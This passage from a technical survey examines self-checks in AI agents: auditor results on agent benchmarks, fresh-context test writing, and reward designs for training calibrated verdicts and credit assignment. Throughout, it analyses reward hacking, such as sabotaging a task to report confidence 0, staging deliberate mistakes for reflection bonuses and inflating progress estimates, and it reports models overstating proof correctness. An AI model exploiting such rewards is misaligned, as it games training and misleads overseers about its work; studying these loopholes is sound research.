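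### Which checks help?

In the harness search described earlier, Parashar and colleagues let their program, Vestrum, place self-checks at any point in a run. They recorded what each check fixed and broke during development.

Some of these checks revised finished answers. AMA-Bench asks questions about long records of an agent's work, and one auditor compared every answer with the raw record before releasing it. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. About 36 answers were right initially, so the auditor fixed roughly 6% of the wrong answers and broke about 25% of the right ones, and did not meet the break-even condition. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, another auditor changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. Three of those six were correct answers that it replaced with noncommittal ones.

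These counts are small. If a change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as the combined 7 to 15 would occur about 13% of the time. The agents in these trials also ran on small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might judge finished answers better.

A more cautious auditor on AMA-Bench did better. It examined only questions about counts and states, and had instructions to keep the draft answer unless the record contradicted it. It changed 12 answers, repairing 6 and breaking 4. Parashar and colleagues moved the check earlier in their final design, though not because this auditor did poorly. The new check compares each note the agent takes on the record with its source as the agent writes it. In development, it repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. A wrong note can spoil several later answers, so catching it early can prevent several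 errors. The new check also never changes a finished answer, so it can't turn a correct one into a hedge.

A check that acts early can still lower the score. UltraHorizon is a benchmark in which an agent must discover the rules of a simulated environment through a long series of experiments. One check stopped the agent from committing to a rule until its evidence was varied enough. It held the agent back in every episode, and the score was 26.7 with the check and 36.7 without it. Vestrum kept a different version, which replays the logged observations against the proposed rule and can hold back an answer at most three times. A fixed threshold is a crude way to decide when there is enough evidence, and some developers instead train agents to gather enough before answering.

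On software tasks from Terminal-Bench, agents that had to write and grade their own probes before making a fix performed the same as agents with no check, but cost 1.3 times as much. The edit gate that Vestrum kept, which requires an invariant and a test script, may also have added little, because Vestrum's written repair procedure had already led the agent to produce both in development. The harness as a whole raised the share of hidden checks passed from 63.7% to 70.3% on eight new tasks, but Parashar and colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from the gate.

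Late checks can sometimes help too, at least for code. One checker tried to break the delivered program by running tests on it, and results improved on two tasks, but it used 18 to 43 times as many tokens. A more limited auditor with tools raised the number of checks passed on one task from 11 out of 15 to between 13 and 15, but made no clear difference across six tasks.

### Tests by a second reader

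An agent's tests can miss problems it did not think to test for. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured this on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a specification and a few visible tests. It wrote the service and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix any failures. A second copy of the model then wrote tests in a fresh context, where it could not see the first agent's reasoning or tests. It started with only the specification and saw the code later.

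Sion and April compared the two sets of tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault. Over five runs per service, the builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the fresh tests caught 95.4%. Eleven faults were easier to catch with the fresh tests, one was easier with the builder's, and 34 showed no difference. Sion and April had registered this comparison in advance, and the result is statistically significant. The fresh tests had no advantage on the equipment loans service, where both sets caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

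The builder's tests missed two faults in the payments service. Each payment request carries a key, so that the service can recognise a repeated request and charge the customer only once. The specification ties this key to the user. One planted fault tied it to the login session instead, so repeating the request after a new login could charge the customer twice. The builder had written this part correctly every time but had never tested it. Its tests caught neither this fault nor a similar one in any run, while the fresh tests caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

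A fresh context may help because the second reader does not start with the builder's idea of what matters, and perhaps also because it is less biased towards the work. But the second reader also used about 126,000 additional tokens per service and could add tests after seeing which small code changes its first tests missed. Sion and April did not give the builder the same opportunity, so extra effort could explain part of the difference. A reader that saw only the specification, not the code, caught 90.6% of the faults using about half as many tokens.

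Tests written by GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than the builder, caught 85.1% of the faults, no better than the builder did. This result doesn't support the earlier idea that a checker should be a different model. It doesn't refute the idea either, because GPT-5.5 may have written weaker tests in this setting, and Sion and April compared only one pair of models.

Fresh tests also raised false alarms. Every program the builder submitted was correct, yet 8 of the 15 failed at least one fresh test, even after Sion and April corrected for a fault in their test-running software. Some of these tests required behaviour that the specification left open. The false alarms did not make any program incorrect, because the builder could reject complaints that contradicted the specification. An agent that accepted every complaint might have done worse.

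### Cause and correlation

The failure counts from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon are descriptive. Neither benchmark varied how much agents checked their work, so the link between poor checking and failed tasks depends on how researchers, or GPT-5.5, interpreted each failure. The evidence on test writing, which compares different models and different runs of the same model, is also correlational.

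The prompt experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to a causal test, but they do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone. They ran each prompt only once per task and took the original runs from a public leaderboard. Some of those runs used other versions of the harness or reached the model through a different provider. Of the four models, only GPT-5.2 used the same harness version under both prompts, and its total did not change.

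Sion and April do have a causal result, since both sets of tests were run on the same planted faults, but it is for the combined effect of a fresh context and extra work. The effect is on catching faults rather than on finishing tasks, because the builder's programs were already correct.

The most direct evidence that self-checks raise an agent's score comes from Parashar and colleagues, who switched off the checks in the harnesses that Vestrum had found for two benchmarks. Without the checks, the score on a group of grid-based UltraHorizon tasks fell from 70.8 to 64.1, and accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. The original harness, without any of Vestrum's changes, scored 56.5 and 71.5%, so the checks account for about half of the improvement on each benchmark. The drop appeared in every repetition, but the repetitions tested only one harness per benchmark. The other changes in those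 harnesses had developed alongside the checks, so the same checks might add less to a different agent.

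## How can a self-check be rewarded?

Vestrum's checks were added around the model, but reinforcement learning can train the model itself to check its work by scoring its self-checks. Scoring a self-check requires a source of truth to compare its verdict with, and the designs so far differ mainly in which source they use. Some use hidden tests or a command's output, while others use a simulator with access to the answer or the agent's own second look after the run. This choice also determines how an agent could earn the reward without checking well.

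### Matching the verdict to the result

The simplest design gives a reward of 1 if the agent's "pass" or "fail" verdict at the end of a run matches the hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. This works badly when one result is much more common than the other. If 80% of runs fail, an agent that always answers "fail" averages 0.8 without looking at its work. An agent that checks its work and correctly judges 75% of the successful runs and 75% of the failed ones averages only 0.75, so training would favour the constant answer. Long tasks are especially prone to this problem because most runs on them fail.

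Always giving the same verdict can also weaken the agent's incentive to do the task. Suppose a trainer adds the verdict reward to the outcome reward. An agent that always says "fail" gets 1 for the repair and 0 for the verdict if it fixes the bug, and 0 for the repair and 1 for the verdict if it doesn't. The total is 1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to fix the bug. Giving the verdict a lower weight restores some of the incentive. A trainer can also apply the verdict reward only to the verdict's tokens, so that it cannot cancel the reward for the repair.

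Trainers can remove the advantage of always giving the same answer by giving more weight to the rarer result. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for mathematics problems, weights the correct and incorrect answers in each training batch so that each group contributes half of the total. If 20% of runs pass, each pass gets a weight of 2.5 and each failure a weight of 0.625. Always answering "fail" then earns 0.5, while the agent that is right 75% of the time still earns 0.75.

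Reweighting has a drawback, because 80% of runs still fail in ordinary use. At that failure rate, the 75% accurate checker is right only 43% of the time when it passes a repair, because it accepts more broken repairs than working ones. An agent that reports how likely its repair is to work would serve users better.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score does this by charging the squared difference between the reported probability $q$ and the result $y$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the true success rate is 0.3. Reporting 0.3 then costs

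$$0.3 \times (1-0.3)^2 + 0.7 \times (0-0.3)^2 = 0.21$$

on average, while reporting 1 costs 0.7 and reporting 0 costs 0.3. In general, if the true rate is $p$, the expected cost is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The agent can change only the second term, which is zero when the report is honest. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The informative checker also gets a better Brier score without reweighting. When 20% of runs pass, reporting 0.2 every time gives an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. The 75% checker can report 0.43 when a repair looks good and 0.08 when it looks bad, which lowers the average to 0.13.

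However, the score by itself still rewards sabotage. An agent that submits an empty patch and reports a probability of 0 is always right and pays nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward for a correct answer. The method, RLCR, uses

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If the model reports honestly, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. This reward increases with $p$, and deliberate failure earns 0, so the model always gains from a better answer.

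The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that lacks this second property. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, which has no upper limit. If a model has a success rate of 0.3 and reports it honestly, a reward of $y$ minus that penalty averages −0.31. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately writing a wrong answer and reporting 0. Damani and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a bounded scoring rule.

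The RLCR experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On HotpotQA, this error was 0.37 after training with an ordinary correctness reward and 0.03 after RLCR, with similar accuracy. On mathematics, the figures were 0.26 and 0.10.

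On tasks outside the training set, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the untrained model, while RLCR improved it. Even with RLCR, calibration error was often large, so a model that states 70% confidence on an unfamiliar task may not be right 70% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful check. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to distrust.

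### Two further designs for single answers

LaSeR and DeepSeekMath-V2 also come from single-answer reasoning, where a model writes one solution and takes no actions in an environment.

Earlier methods generated a solution and then a separate verification, which doubles the computation per sample according to Yang and colleagues. Their method, LaSeR, instead reads the verdict from the probability that the model assigns to one chosen token immediately after its solution. This token, which the model otherwise never uses, stands for "this solution is correct".

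The derivation starts from the verdict-matching reward $\hat r$, combined with the usual drift penalty, here of strength $\beta$. A known result says that the best policy $\pi$ for this objective satisfies

$$\hat r(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $z$ is the token that follows the solution and $Z$ is a sum over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability under the reference model and by $e^{\hat r(z)/\beta}$. Only the two verdict tokens can earn a reward, and the reference model almost never produces them. For unused tokens, Yang and colleagues measured probabilities below $e^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the reward multiplies such a probability by $e^{10}$, which still leaves less than 0.00005. $Z$ is therefore close to 1, and its logarithm is close to 0.

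For the token that means "correct", $\hat r$ equals the true reward $r$ for the solution, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reference probability of this token also hardly varies between problems, so a constant $c$ can replace its logarithm. This gives the score

$$s = \beta\,(\log \pi(z_{\mathrm{correct}}) - c)$$

and training minimises $(s - r)^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = -20$, the token's probability should be about 2 in a billion after a wrong solution and 45 in a million after a right one. It practically never appears in the output, but the two cases are easy to tell apart.

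The loss is a squared error, like the Brier score, so if a solution has a 30% chance of being right, the best value of $s$ is 0.3. Reweighting changes this. With the weights for an 80% failure rate, the best value for a solution with a 20% chance of being right is 0.5. The reweighted score can therefore rank solutions well, but it is not an estimate of the probability that a solution is right.

Yang and colleagues report high verdict accuracy on mathematics for models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. The added loss trains a prediction, so the model has little opportunity to game it. However, Yang and colleagues also blend the score into the reward for the solution, so the model's own verdict partly determines its reward. For agents, the bigger limitation is that the verdict comes from a single token. That token can summarise what the model has already worked out, but the model can't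 run a test or look something up as part of the check.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) rewards a written assessment instead. DeepSeek found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to claim the proof was correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. In the new design, the model writes a proof, reviews it and gives it a mark $\hat s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. A trained verifier gives the proof its own mark $s$, and a second check gives a rating $m$ for whether the flaws described in the review are real. If the format is valid, the reward is

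$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |\hat s - s|)\,m$$

With a sound review, a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model marks it 0, and no reward if the model marks it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate mark earns 1. The model gains nothing by writing a bad proof on purpose, because a real attempt that it marks 0 would earn at least as much.

The formula uses the absolute error, so unlike the Brier score it does not reward the model for expressing doubt. If a proof has a 70% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the proof a 1 rather than the middle mark. A larger weakness is that another model provides the score treated as the truth. A flawed proof that the verifier accepts earns the full reward, and so does a review that makes the same mistake as the verifier. DeepSeek countered this by running the verifier many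 times on difficult proofs and using the results to train it further. With a lot of computation at test time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding honest assessments.

### Forecasts that execution can test

The environment responds after every turn, and an agent's self-check can be scored against those responses. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train coding agents to predict what their commands will do. Before each command, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast and a decision to "trust" the forecast or "abstain". The agent forecasts whether a check will pass, fail or give no usable result, and whether the command will exit cleanly. In the calendar repair, an agent about to run its leap-year script on the unrepaired library should forecast that the check will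 fail and the command will exit cleanly, and it should trust that forecast.

After the command runs, a fixed program reads the result. When the task is to repair a software project, the trust decision is scored only if the command was a check that clearly passed or failed. About 13% of turns in the training demonstrations met this condition.

| Decision | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Entirely right, clean exit | +0.05 |
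| Trust | Entirely right, command crashes | 0 |
| Trust | Wrong in either part | −0.0625 |
| Abstain | Right or wrong | −0.02 |

If a clean-exit forecast is right with probability $p$, trusting it earns an average reward of $0.1125p - 0.0625$. This is positive when $p$ is above 56%, but it is better than the penalty for abstaining when $p$ is above 38%. Ge and colleagues chose the lower threshold deliberately, because the agent abstained before every check in the demonstrations, and a low threshold lets it drop that habit while its forecasts are still poor. However, this means an agent can earn more by trusting a forecast that is probably wrong than by abstaining.

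The rule gives no bonus for predicting an unusable result, because the agent can produce one at will. It could write a test command so obscure that the program can't read the output, predict exactly that, and be right every time. Correctly predicted crashes also earn nothing, so the agent gains nothing by running a command that is sure to crash. A separate prediction loss trains the forecast towards the actual result.

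An agent can still benefit from base rates without thinking ahead. In the demonstrations, 63% of the definite forecasts were passes. If checks passed at that rate, an agent that always forecast a pass and trusted it would receive slightly more than 0 per check, and more as its code improved. It could also rerun a test whose result it already knew, since the reward is the same for the tenth run as for the first. An agent could cheat more directly by changing the tests, but Ge and colleagues examined 2,442 commands that touched test files and found no reward hacking. The reward for the finished task comes from hidden tests in a separate environment.

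The experiment compared agents that were first trained on different versions of the same recorded runs, then trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The first three columns below give the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at three model sizes, in billions of parameters. The last column gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

| Agent after reinforcement learning | 7B | 14B | 32B | Terminal, 9B |
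|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and acts only | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 | 18.0 |
| Also writes a summary | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 | 20.2 |
| Also forecasts, with prediction loss only | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 22.5 |
| Full ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 24.7 |

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons of a trained self-check, and full ANTE leads in every column. The last step adds both the reward for trust decisions and a new way of dividing credit among turns, so its gain of 1.8 to 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified can't be attributed to the trust reward alone. The reported standard errors, 0.9 to 1.7 points for ANTE on that benchmark, come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

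During training, the accuracy of the 32B model's forecasts of check results rose from 44% to 69%. Some of this gain could come from better code rather than better forecasting, because results are easier to predict when most checks pass.

On command-line tasks, the hidden tests run only after the agent has finished. The trust reward for these tasks depends on one forecast the agent makes on its last turn about whether the whole task will pass. This is close to the verdict-matching design, but it also lets the agent abstain.

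Ge and colleagues also used the trained forecasts to choose actions. When the agent abstains or expects a failure, it drafts three alternative actions and executes the one with the best forecast. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, and the 7B model used about 1.3 times as many tokens. The selection rule is crude because it ranks expected failures last, even though a script that reproduces a bug is supposed to fail.

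The 32B model also did better than the reason-and-act agent on eleven benchmarks outside agentic coding, averaging 83.3% against 77.1%. The largest gain was 16.7 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to five problems.

### Rewarding the decision to stop

A good forecast is of little use if the agent ignores it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) found that vision-language models often ignore their own forecasts when they have to gather evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, agents would write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then guess.

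Sin and colleagues count evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer has a probability of at least 95%. On the training games, the untrained models gave 64% to 97% of their answers before that point. An outcome reward does not reliably discourage such guesses, because a guess between two cups is right half the time and then earns the full reward.

Having a judge score the agent's stated belief against the true answer has a similar problem. If cups 2 and 4 are equally likely and the judge scores the share of claims that are true, answering "cups 2, 4" always earns one half. Answering "cup 4" earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, which also averages one half, so the agent gains nothing by admitting its uncertainty.

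Sin and colleagues' method, RLVB, takes the truth from the evidence instead. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so it can compute the exact probability $b$ of each possible answer given what the agent has seen. A computed "teacher" uses these probabilities to compare answering now with gathering more evidence. It values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, reduced for elapsed time and for how reliable the agent's answers have been. It values another observation by looking ahead to the evidence that might follow. These values determine the probability $\pi^*(u \mid b)$ with which the teacher would choose action $u$, and the agent's reward is

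$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

When two cups remain, lifting one of them gets a reward of about 0. Answering "cup 4" gets −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is under that cup, because the teacher would give this answer only about six times in 10,000. Training samples several possible turns from the same point in a run and reinforces those with higher rewards than the others.

The reward does not depend on the line in which the agent states its belief. Sin and colleagues also tested rewards that score this line against the exact probabilities. The following success rates are for Qwen3-VL-4B trained on the HiddenGames tasks. It was tested on new games of the same kind and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, Pro-Worlds (visual puzzles seen through a small window) and RoboQuest (tasks in simulated kitchens).

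| What training rewards | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, but the model states its belief | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| The stated belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| The action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding only the belief brought no gain on the training games and lowered success elsewhere. That run also dropped a rule that blocked reinforcement of actions the teacher rejects, so the change in reward may not explain the whole difference. Adding the belief reward to the action reward did not help either. It taught the agent to answer almost every time its belief line named a single possibility. On HiddenGames, when the line named one possibility but the evidence still allowed several, the agent answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% when training rewarded only the action.

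With a larger training sample, the action reward raised success over the untrained models in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 17.1 percentage points on average. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered success by 1.0 point. PPO with a model judging the stated beliefs raised it by 7.9 points, but did better than RLVB in only one of the nine. RLVB's success rate varied by up to 4 points between training runs, which is small compared with most of these gains.

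The trained agents answered in at most 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own line named several possibilities. Untrained models that wrote the same kind of line answered in 3% to 68% of such turns. Almost all of the gain came from answering less often in these turns, so training had taught the agents to act on a self-check they could already perform. Their stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate than before, their steps did not reveal more, and their answers were no more likely to be right at the same level of evidence.

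An easier remedy is for the harness to reject the first answer and prompt the agent to check its evidence. This raised the untrained models' success by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest. The gain was less than 2 points elsewhere, mostly because the agents repeated their answers.

Agents cannot game RLVB by lucky guessing, but it penalizes stalling only lightly. The penalty for a useless extra step is a small time discount, typically about 0.2, whereas the penalty for answering early can exceed 7. The trained agents left 19% of HiddenGames runs without an answer, up from 7%. Nearly all of these runs were in Minesweeper, where the agents kept going after their steps had stopped revealing anything.

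The design also requires a simulator that can list every possible answer and compute its probability. Without one, the reward can't be computed. For the calendar repair, nobody can list every possible patch and the probability that each is right. The trained behaviour can still carry over to tasks without such a simulator, as it did on RoboQuest.

### Rules for planning and reflection

Judging a self-check against the record of the run takes much less work. *RLVMR* (2025) has the agent tag its reasoning as planning, exploration, reflection or monitoring, and a program awards bonuses by rule. A planning step earns a bonus if the run succeeds, and an exploration step earns one if it reaches an object or place that the agent has not tried before. A reflection step earns one if it follows failed attempts and the agent's next action corrects them. These bonuses supplement the outcome reward, and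 the program also checks that the agent uses the tags properly.

On simulated household tasks and school science experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 83.6% success on the hardest set of unfamiliar tasks. It also repeated fewer actions and recovered better from errors.

The rules depend on the tag and on what happened around it, not on what the agent wrote. An agent could therefore make a harmless mistake on purpose, tag the next step as reflection and correct itself to collect the bonus. The planning bonus also goes to any tagged plan in a successful run, even one the agent ignored. Such rules are easiest to write for simulated worlds, where a program can tell whether an action failed or a room is new. For the calendar repair, a rule would have to determine whether an edit corrected an earlier mistake, which is close to the problem the agent is trying to solve.

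### Judging progress after the run

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent itself judge its progress, but only after it knows how the run ended. The design followed a pilot study on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When agents were prompted to estimate their progress before each action, success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one example, the agent assumed a colour was already selected when it was only available, and estimated its progress at 80%.

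Ma and colleagues then had the same models review completed runs whose outcome was known, and used the annotated runs as examples in the prompt. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. When the examples had random progress figures and made-up explanations, success still reached 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the gain came from seeing the runs, not from the annotations.

Their training method, RePro, builds on this. The agent gives a progress estimate $\tilde p_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step $t$. After the run, it sees the outcome and reassesses every step, which gives a second set of estimates $p_t$. The main additional reward for a step is the progress made according to the later review:

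$$r_t = \beta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

The reward also includes terms for a valid format and for agreement between the two sets of estimates. It penalises estimates made during the run if they do not start at 0, or if they do not end at 1 when the run succeeds. The agent first learns how to review a run through a short phase of imitating reviews written by a DeepSeek model.

Over a whole run, the progress rewards add up to $\beta(p_T - p_1)$, where $T$ is the last step. Exaggerating progress in the middle therefore can't raise the total, though it can shift credit between steps. The reward itself doesn't prevent a failed run from earning a large total if the review puts its final progress near 1. The review is done with the true outcome known, which guards against this. Training also reinforces only what the agent wrote during the run, not the review, so it does not directly reward inflated reviews.

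The agreement reward is easier to exploit, because an agent could raise both sets of estimates steadily with the number of steps. The smallest comparison agent's estimates rose in a nearly straight line whether the run succeeded or failed.

RePro raised success rates on WebShop for all three model sizes. Late in training, success rates averaged 76%, 80% and 80% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with 67%, 68% and 75% for agents trained with progress prompts but no progress rewards. In an ablation that kept the imitation phase but removed the rewards from reviews, the best success rates were 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro's, or 12 to 17 of the 256 test tasks.

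The results elsewhere are less clear. On ALFWorld, RePro raised the small model's average from 78% to 96%, but for the 7B model, a variant that only penalised badly formatted progress estimates did as well as RePro, at about 98%. Another variant rewarded agents directly for the estimates they wrote during the run, and the small model's average fell to 66%.

Ma and colleagues also report that RePro's progress estimates separate successful from failed runs by 6 to 32 points, compared with less than 2 for the comparison agents. But the comparison agents made their estimates during the run, while RePro's come from reviews written after the agent had learned the outcome. Much of RePro's advantage could come from knowing the outcome, so the result is weak evidence that the trained agents can recognise a failing run while there is still time to change course.

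## How is credit divided among the steps of a long run?

RePro's rewards shift credit from one step of a run to another, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit. Suppose an agent attempts the calendar repair four times and only the first attempt passes the hidden tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. Every turn in the first run therefore gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every turn in the other three runs gets about −0.58.

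Suppose also that in the second run the agent tests its patch on the year 1900, finds that the patch wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and then breaks another part of the library while fixing the bug. The test was the best step in the run, but training discourages it as strongly as the edit that broke the library.

Over many runs, such errors partly cancel. Suppose the leap-year test raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, and the agent runs it in half of its attempts. In large groups, the test then has an average advantage of about +0.12, so training eventually favours it. But in any single run its advantage is 1.73 if the run succeeds and −0.58 if it fails, and it takes more than 300 runs with the test before the average is two standard errors above zero. A run of 200 turns contains many such choices. Giving every turn the same credit is therefore slow and noisy, but not consistently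 wrong. A method that divides credit has to add information about the steps without adding new errors.

### Separate credit for writing tests

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives code and tests separate rewards. During training, the model has up to three turns to solve a programming-competition problem. In each turn it writes a program and then test cases, and a Python interpreter runs the program on those tests. The model reads the results before the next turn.

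For each problem, the trainer has hidden tests and a reference program known to be correct. Let $p_n$ be the share of hidden tests that the program in turn $n$ passes. The first program earns $g_1 = 5p_1$, and each later one earns its improvement over the one before, $g_n = 5(p_n - p_{n-1})$. The tests in turn $n$ earn $v_n$, the share of them that the reference program passes, which measures whether their expected answers are right. The turn-level returns are then

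$$R_{\text{program}} = g_n, \qquad R_{\text{tests}} = v_n + g_{n+1}$$

so the tests also get credit for any improvement in the next program. Every token additionally receives the outcome reward for the final program, and the advantage is the sum of the two minus the prediction of a second model, as in PPO. Jin and colleagues call this turn-aware PPO, and a later abstract of *ReVeal* calls it TAPO.

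Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, three of the model's four test cases are valid, and the second program passes all the hidden tests. The first program gets a reward of 2, the test cases get 0.75 + 3 = 3.75, and the second program gets 3. If the second program is no better than the first, the test cases still get 0.75. The agent therefore gets some credit for valid tests even when it fails to use them, which isn't possible with GRPO's single advantage.

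Programs get no turn-level credit for the tests that follow them, because the model could otherwise collect the testing reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to test. However, $v_n$ measures whether a test is valid but not whether it could expose a fault, so a single trivial test earns the full 1. The incentive to write a more demanding test comes from the improvement it may bring to a later program, so the last tests in a run lack this incentive.

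The ablation on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, separates the loop from the way it divides credit.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| Outcome reward, one attempt without tools | 33.9% |
| Outcome reward, up to six turns of code and tests | 37.5% |
| Turn-level credit, up to six turns of code and tests | 38.0% |

ReVeal scores 4.1 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, but 3.6 of those points come with the loop and only 0.5 with turn-level credit. Jin and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so half a point could be noise. The training curves are somewhat stronger evidence for turn-level credit. With an outcome reward alone, the accuracy of the first program declined late in training and the outputs grew longer. With turn-level credit, the share of valid tests rose faster and more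 steadily, from about 50% to nearly 90%.

The valid tests matter most when the model is in use, because there is no reference program to filter out wrong tests. Jin and colleagues also trained DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. It solved 36.9% of problems with its first program, 39.5% by turn 3, the last turn used in training, and 42.4% by turn 19. The later abstract reports that improvement continued for more than 20 turns. Revision fixed about a tenth of the programs that were wrong at first and broke fewer than one in 500 of those that were right, so these checks easily meet the break-even condition.

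The same model trained to answer in one attempt solved 36.5%, almost exactly the same as ReVeal's first program, so ReVeal's advantage comes from checking and repairing, not from better first attempts. The results do not show that turn-level credit allows the model to continue past three turns, because the ablation used a different model and stopped at six turns.

### Rescaling credit by the agent's own scores

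A search agent has no reference program to validate its checks. In *Evaluate-as-Action*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's own assessment instead. Their method, EvalAct, requires the agent to write a comment on the retrieved documents after every search and score them from 0 to 10. A program then sends the agent one of three fixed messages. For a score of 3 or less, for example, the message is to ignore the results and search again with different words.

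The reward for the run is the overlap between the final answer and the correct one, or 0 if the agent skipped an evaluation or broke the format. Process-Calibrated Advantage Rescaling (PCAR) then adjusts the run's GRPO advantage $A$ for each search and its evaluation. If $z_k$ is the score in segment $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that run, the adjusted advantage is

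$$\hat A_k = A \cdot \max\left(1 + \lambda_k\,\frac{z_k - \mu}{\sigma},\; \delta\right), \qquad \lambda_k = 0.1 + 0.4\,\frac{z_k}{10}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose an agent scores three searches 2, 5 and 8. The multipliers are 0.78, 1 and 1.51. With the advantages from the opening example, the three segments get 1.35, 1.73 and 2.62 if the run succeeds, and −0.45, −0.58 and −0.87 if it fails. A high score raises the stakes, which Shu and colleagues expect to discourage overconfidence. Giving every search the same score has no effect, because only differences within a run count.

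The multiplier is never negative, so PCAR cannot reverse the sign of the advantage. An agent that correctly scores useless documents 2 in a failed run is still discouraged from doing so, though less strongly. In a successful run, that correct low score receives less credit than a score of 8. PCAR applies the same multiplier to a search and to the agent's evaluation of the results, even though an excellent evaluation can follow a bad search.

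Shu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on four sets of questions that need facts from several documents.

| Training | Average exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no evaluation step | 33.5% |
| Evaluation step, ordinary GRPO | 39.8% |
| Evaluation step and PCAR | 41.0% |

As with ReVeal, most of the gain comes from adding the check rather than from how training credits it. The gain from PCAR may be smaller than the 1.2 points in this table. In Shu and colleagues' comparison of rescaling strengths, the standard setting averages 40.1%, only 0.3 points above training without PCAR. They do not explain why the two gains differ.

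The 6.3-point gain from the evaluation step also may not come only from the agent's judgement, because the comparison removes both the scores and the fixed messages. Advice such as "search again" could account for part of the gain. A run with the messages but random scores would separate the two effects. Across seven benchmarks, EvalAct averaged 44.0% with the 3B model and 47.1% with a 7B model, compared with 40.5% and 45.5% for AutoRefine, the strongest competing method. AutoRefine did better on two of the three sets of simpler questions, where one search is often enough.

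### Credit from the turns an agent cites

An agent on a long run already does a kind of self-assessment when it runs out of context and has to decide what to keep. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to assign credit. When the text reaches a set length, the agent replaces its history with a summary and cites, by number, the earlier turns that held critical evidence. It also gives citations at the end of the run.

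An agent could cite every turn, or cite the wrong ones, so Yin and colleagues compare its citations with those in other runs on the same question. Two searches count as the same if they retrieve mostly the same documents. Each cited turn then gets a weight that multiplies the run's advantage. Uncited turns keep a weight of 1.

| Run that contains the cited turn | Runs that cite a matching turn | Weight |
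|---|---|---|
| Successful | At least two successful runs, no failed run | $w_s$, the largest boost |
| Successful | At least one failed run | 1, no boost |
| Successful | Any other case | $\beta$, the ordinary boost |
| Failed | At least two failed runs, no successful run | $w_f$, an added penalty |
| Failed | Any other case | 1 |

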